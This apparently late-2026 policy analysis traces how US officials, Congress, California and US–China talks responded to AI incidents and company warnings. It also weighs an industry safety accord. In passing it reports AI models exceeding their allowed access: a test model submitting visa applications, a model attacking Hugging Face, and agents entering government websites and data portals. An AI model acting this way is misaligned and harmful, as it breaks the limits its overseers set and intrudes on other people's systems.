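On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force first formally met on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks that will cover "model control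 and accountability", and one of its leaders is building a system through which companies can report breaches and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in October. It will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It focuses mainly on criminals and foreign governments that exploit AI, rather than on companies that lose control of it.

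By early December the accord had mostly produced deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the first meetings of their board committees by the January deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The White House's account, as CNA reports it, mentions no penalty for failing to hire one.

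### Talks with China

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued that an incident channel could be useful if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, because each government might otherwise assume that the other had ordered an attack. But the channel cannot work until the two sides decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue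 on 10 November without saying whether the channel was operating. The plans included exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when they would be negotiated.

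Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Part of what the two governments agreed in 2026 therefore extends an idea older than that year's warnings.

In 67 days, Trump went from saying that AI needed no guardrail except himself to promising guardrails with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, believes that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

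### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the poll question combined AI and data centres, it does not show how many of these voters were worried about control of AI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent of respondents said that AI had developed too fast.

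The new majority will find it easier to pass a bill than to make it law. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 senators on the Democratic side. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. That looks possible, because Hawley supports mandatory testing of frontier models, Kennedy has his own shutdown bill, and Cruz and Thune have been negotiating another. But senators who support one restriction may oppose the next. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both houses. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

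However, Democrats can investigate companies without Trump's agreement, because from January they will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). That is only a request for now, but subpoenas may let the committees learn things that companies have so far disclosed only when it suited them.

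Several bills are ready for the new Congress. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the act applies to internal use, it could cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which Lieu's bill probably could not. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the act with Republican Jay Obernolte, is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by the start of December.

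Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Sanders and Casar have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, but Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, some incoming chairs lobbied against a similar committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

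Chip controls have a better chance of becoming law soon. A bipartisan effort aims to use the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China, and both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said they supported including some limits.

### What caused each response

Timing can rule out causes that came after a policy was decided, but it proves little else, because September had so many warnings that anything Congress did that month came soon after one. Officials' stated reasons help, although officials may prefer to give flattering ones. The content of a measure is often the best evidence, because a rule about hacking was probably prompted more by a hack than by a forecast about superintelligence.

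| Response | Status in December 2026 | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal model review (ordered in June) | Voluntary | Company disclosure of what Mythos Preview could do |
| California auditing laws (signed by 10 September) | Binding | Work that began in 2025 |
| Senate safety talks (September) | No bill | Coxon's resignation, after the Hugging Face attack |
| US–China incident channel (September) | Agreed, not known to be operating | Incidents |
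| White House accord (29 September) | Voluntary | Incidents for its subject, companies for its form |
| Plans for select committees on AI (autumn) | Proposed | Public opinion |
| Limits on chip sales to China (November) | Pending in the defence bill | The Nvidia scandal |

**The federal review** is the best evidence that companies influenced policy. Trump ordered it about two months after Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, and before the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's resignation. The review examines models before release, which also fits a warning about a model that Anthropic had held back. Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed much of the warning, so the administration did not have to rely on Anthropic's word. Growing public distrust of AI may also have contributed. But in the same month as the order, Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models,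 and the review is voluntary and includes no such power. Anthropic probably had more influence on whether there was a review than on how strong it was.

**The California laws** are the only binding measures in the table so far. Both bills date from 2025, so the events of 2026 did not prompt them. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The Hugging Face attack may have made the bills easier to pass, but Amodei's September essay came after Governor Newsom had signed them. Neither law contains the shutdown duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

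**The Senate talks** have the clearest stated cause. People close to them credited Coxon, a departing researcher, rather than the chief executives, who had been giving similar warnings for years. He had given up more to give his warning than they had. However, three senators seldom get a bill nearly ready in two days, so his resignation more likely sped up work that the July attack or earlier lobbying had already prompted. It also failed to produce a bill before the election, so its demonstrable effect was on the senators' attention.

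**The incident channel** closely matches the problem that the Hugging Face attack revealed. Amodei had called for global cooperation 13 days before the two leaders agreed to it, but governments usually take longer than that to prepare summit agreements. OpenAI's disclosures are a more plausible cause, especially because its agents had also got into an Australian government data portal. OpenAI therefore influenced diplomacy mainly through its accidents and its willingness to admit to them.

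Supporters of **the select committees** present them mostly as a response to voters. Representative Bill Foster, who has worried about AI for years, justified a House committee by saying that AI is consistently one of the top issues his voters raise. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats must show Americans that they can deliver on AI safety. Both presumably have other reasons, but they expect this one to persuade their colleagues.

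These causes also overlap. The public learned about many of the incidents from company disclosures, and Coxon's warning was more believable because an attack had already happened. When a policy needs two causes, removing either would prevent it, so their shares of the credit don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that Trump would have sought the accord only after a serious incident, and that it also needed companies willing to sign. Then there would have been no accord if either had been missing.

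### Influence or self-regulation

The accord's content reflects both the incidents and the companies' existing plans. Days before the signing, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed federal agencies' websites, and the accord's first layer is partly about keeping models out of other people's systems. The third layer, outside evaluation, resembles what Amodei and Altman had promised 17 days earlier. The four layers do not include Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. His call for global cooperation was left to the talks with China.

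The companies' influence on the accord also went beyond persuasion, because a voluntary accord can contain only what every signatory accepts. A legislature can impose a law on a company that opposes it, but the accord could not have been stricter than the most reluctant of the six would allow. This gave Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang as much say over its text as Amodei, regardless of what he had written in September.

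The accord added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised on outside evaluation. It may have changed more at xAI and Nvidia, which had not taken part in METR's study of rogue agents.

The accord is less likely to have replaced a law that was about to pass. The Senate talks had stalled before the executives met for lunch, although the senators may have known that an accord was coming. Cruz did not need the accord to block Warner's bill, and he gave other reasons for blocking it. Even if there had been no accord, Congress would probably have gone home to campaign without passing a law.

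The accord did give opponents of a law an alternative to cite. Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" to reporters that afternoon but did not commit to legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to promote the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. If Congress sends Trump a testing bill in 2027, he can answer that the companies already have auditors.

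Supporters of a law can also use the accord, which all six executives signed and which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Once the companies have hired outside auditors, they can hardly call outside audits impractical. They can still argue about who should choose the auditor, what the auditor must test, and whether an official may stop a release after a bad result. The accord leaves the first two questions to the companies and gives officials no power to stop a release. Warner's bill, by contrast, would let a government board set enforceable technical standards.
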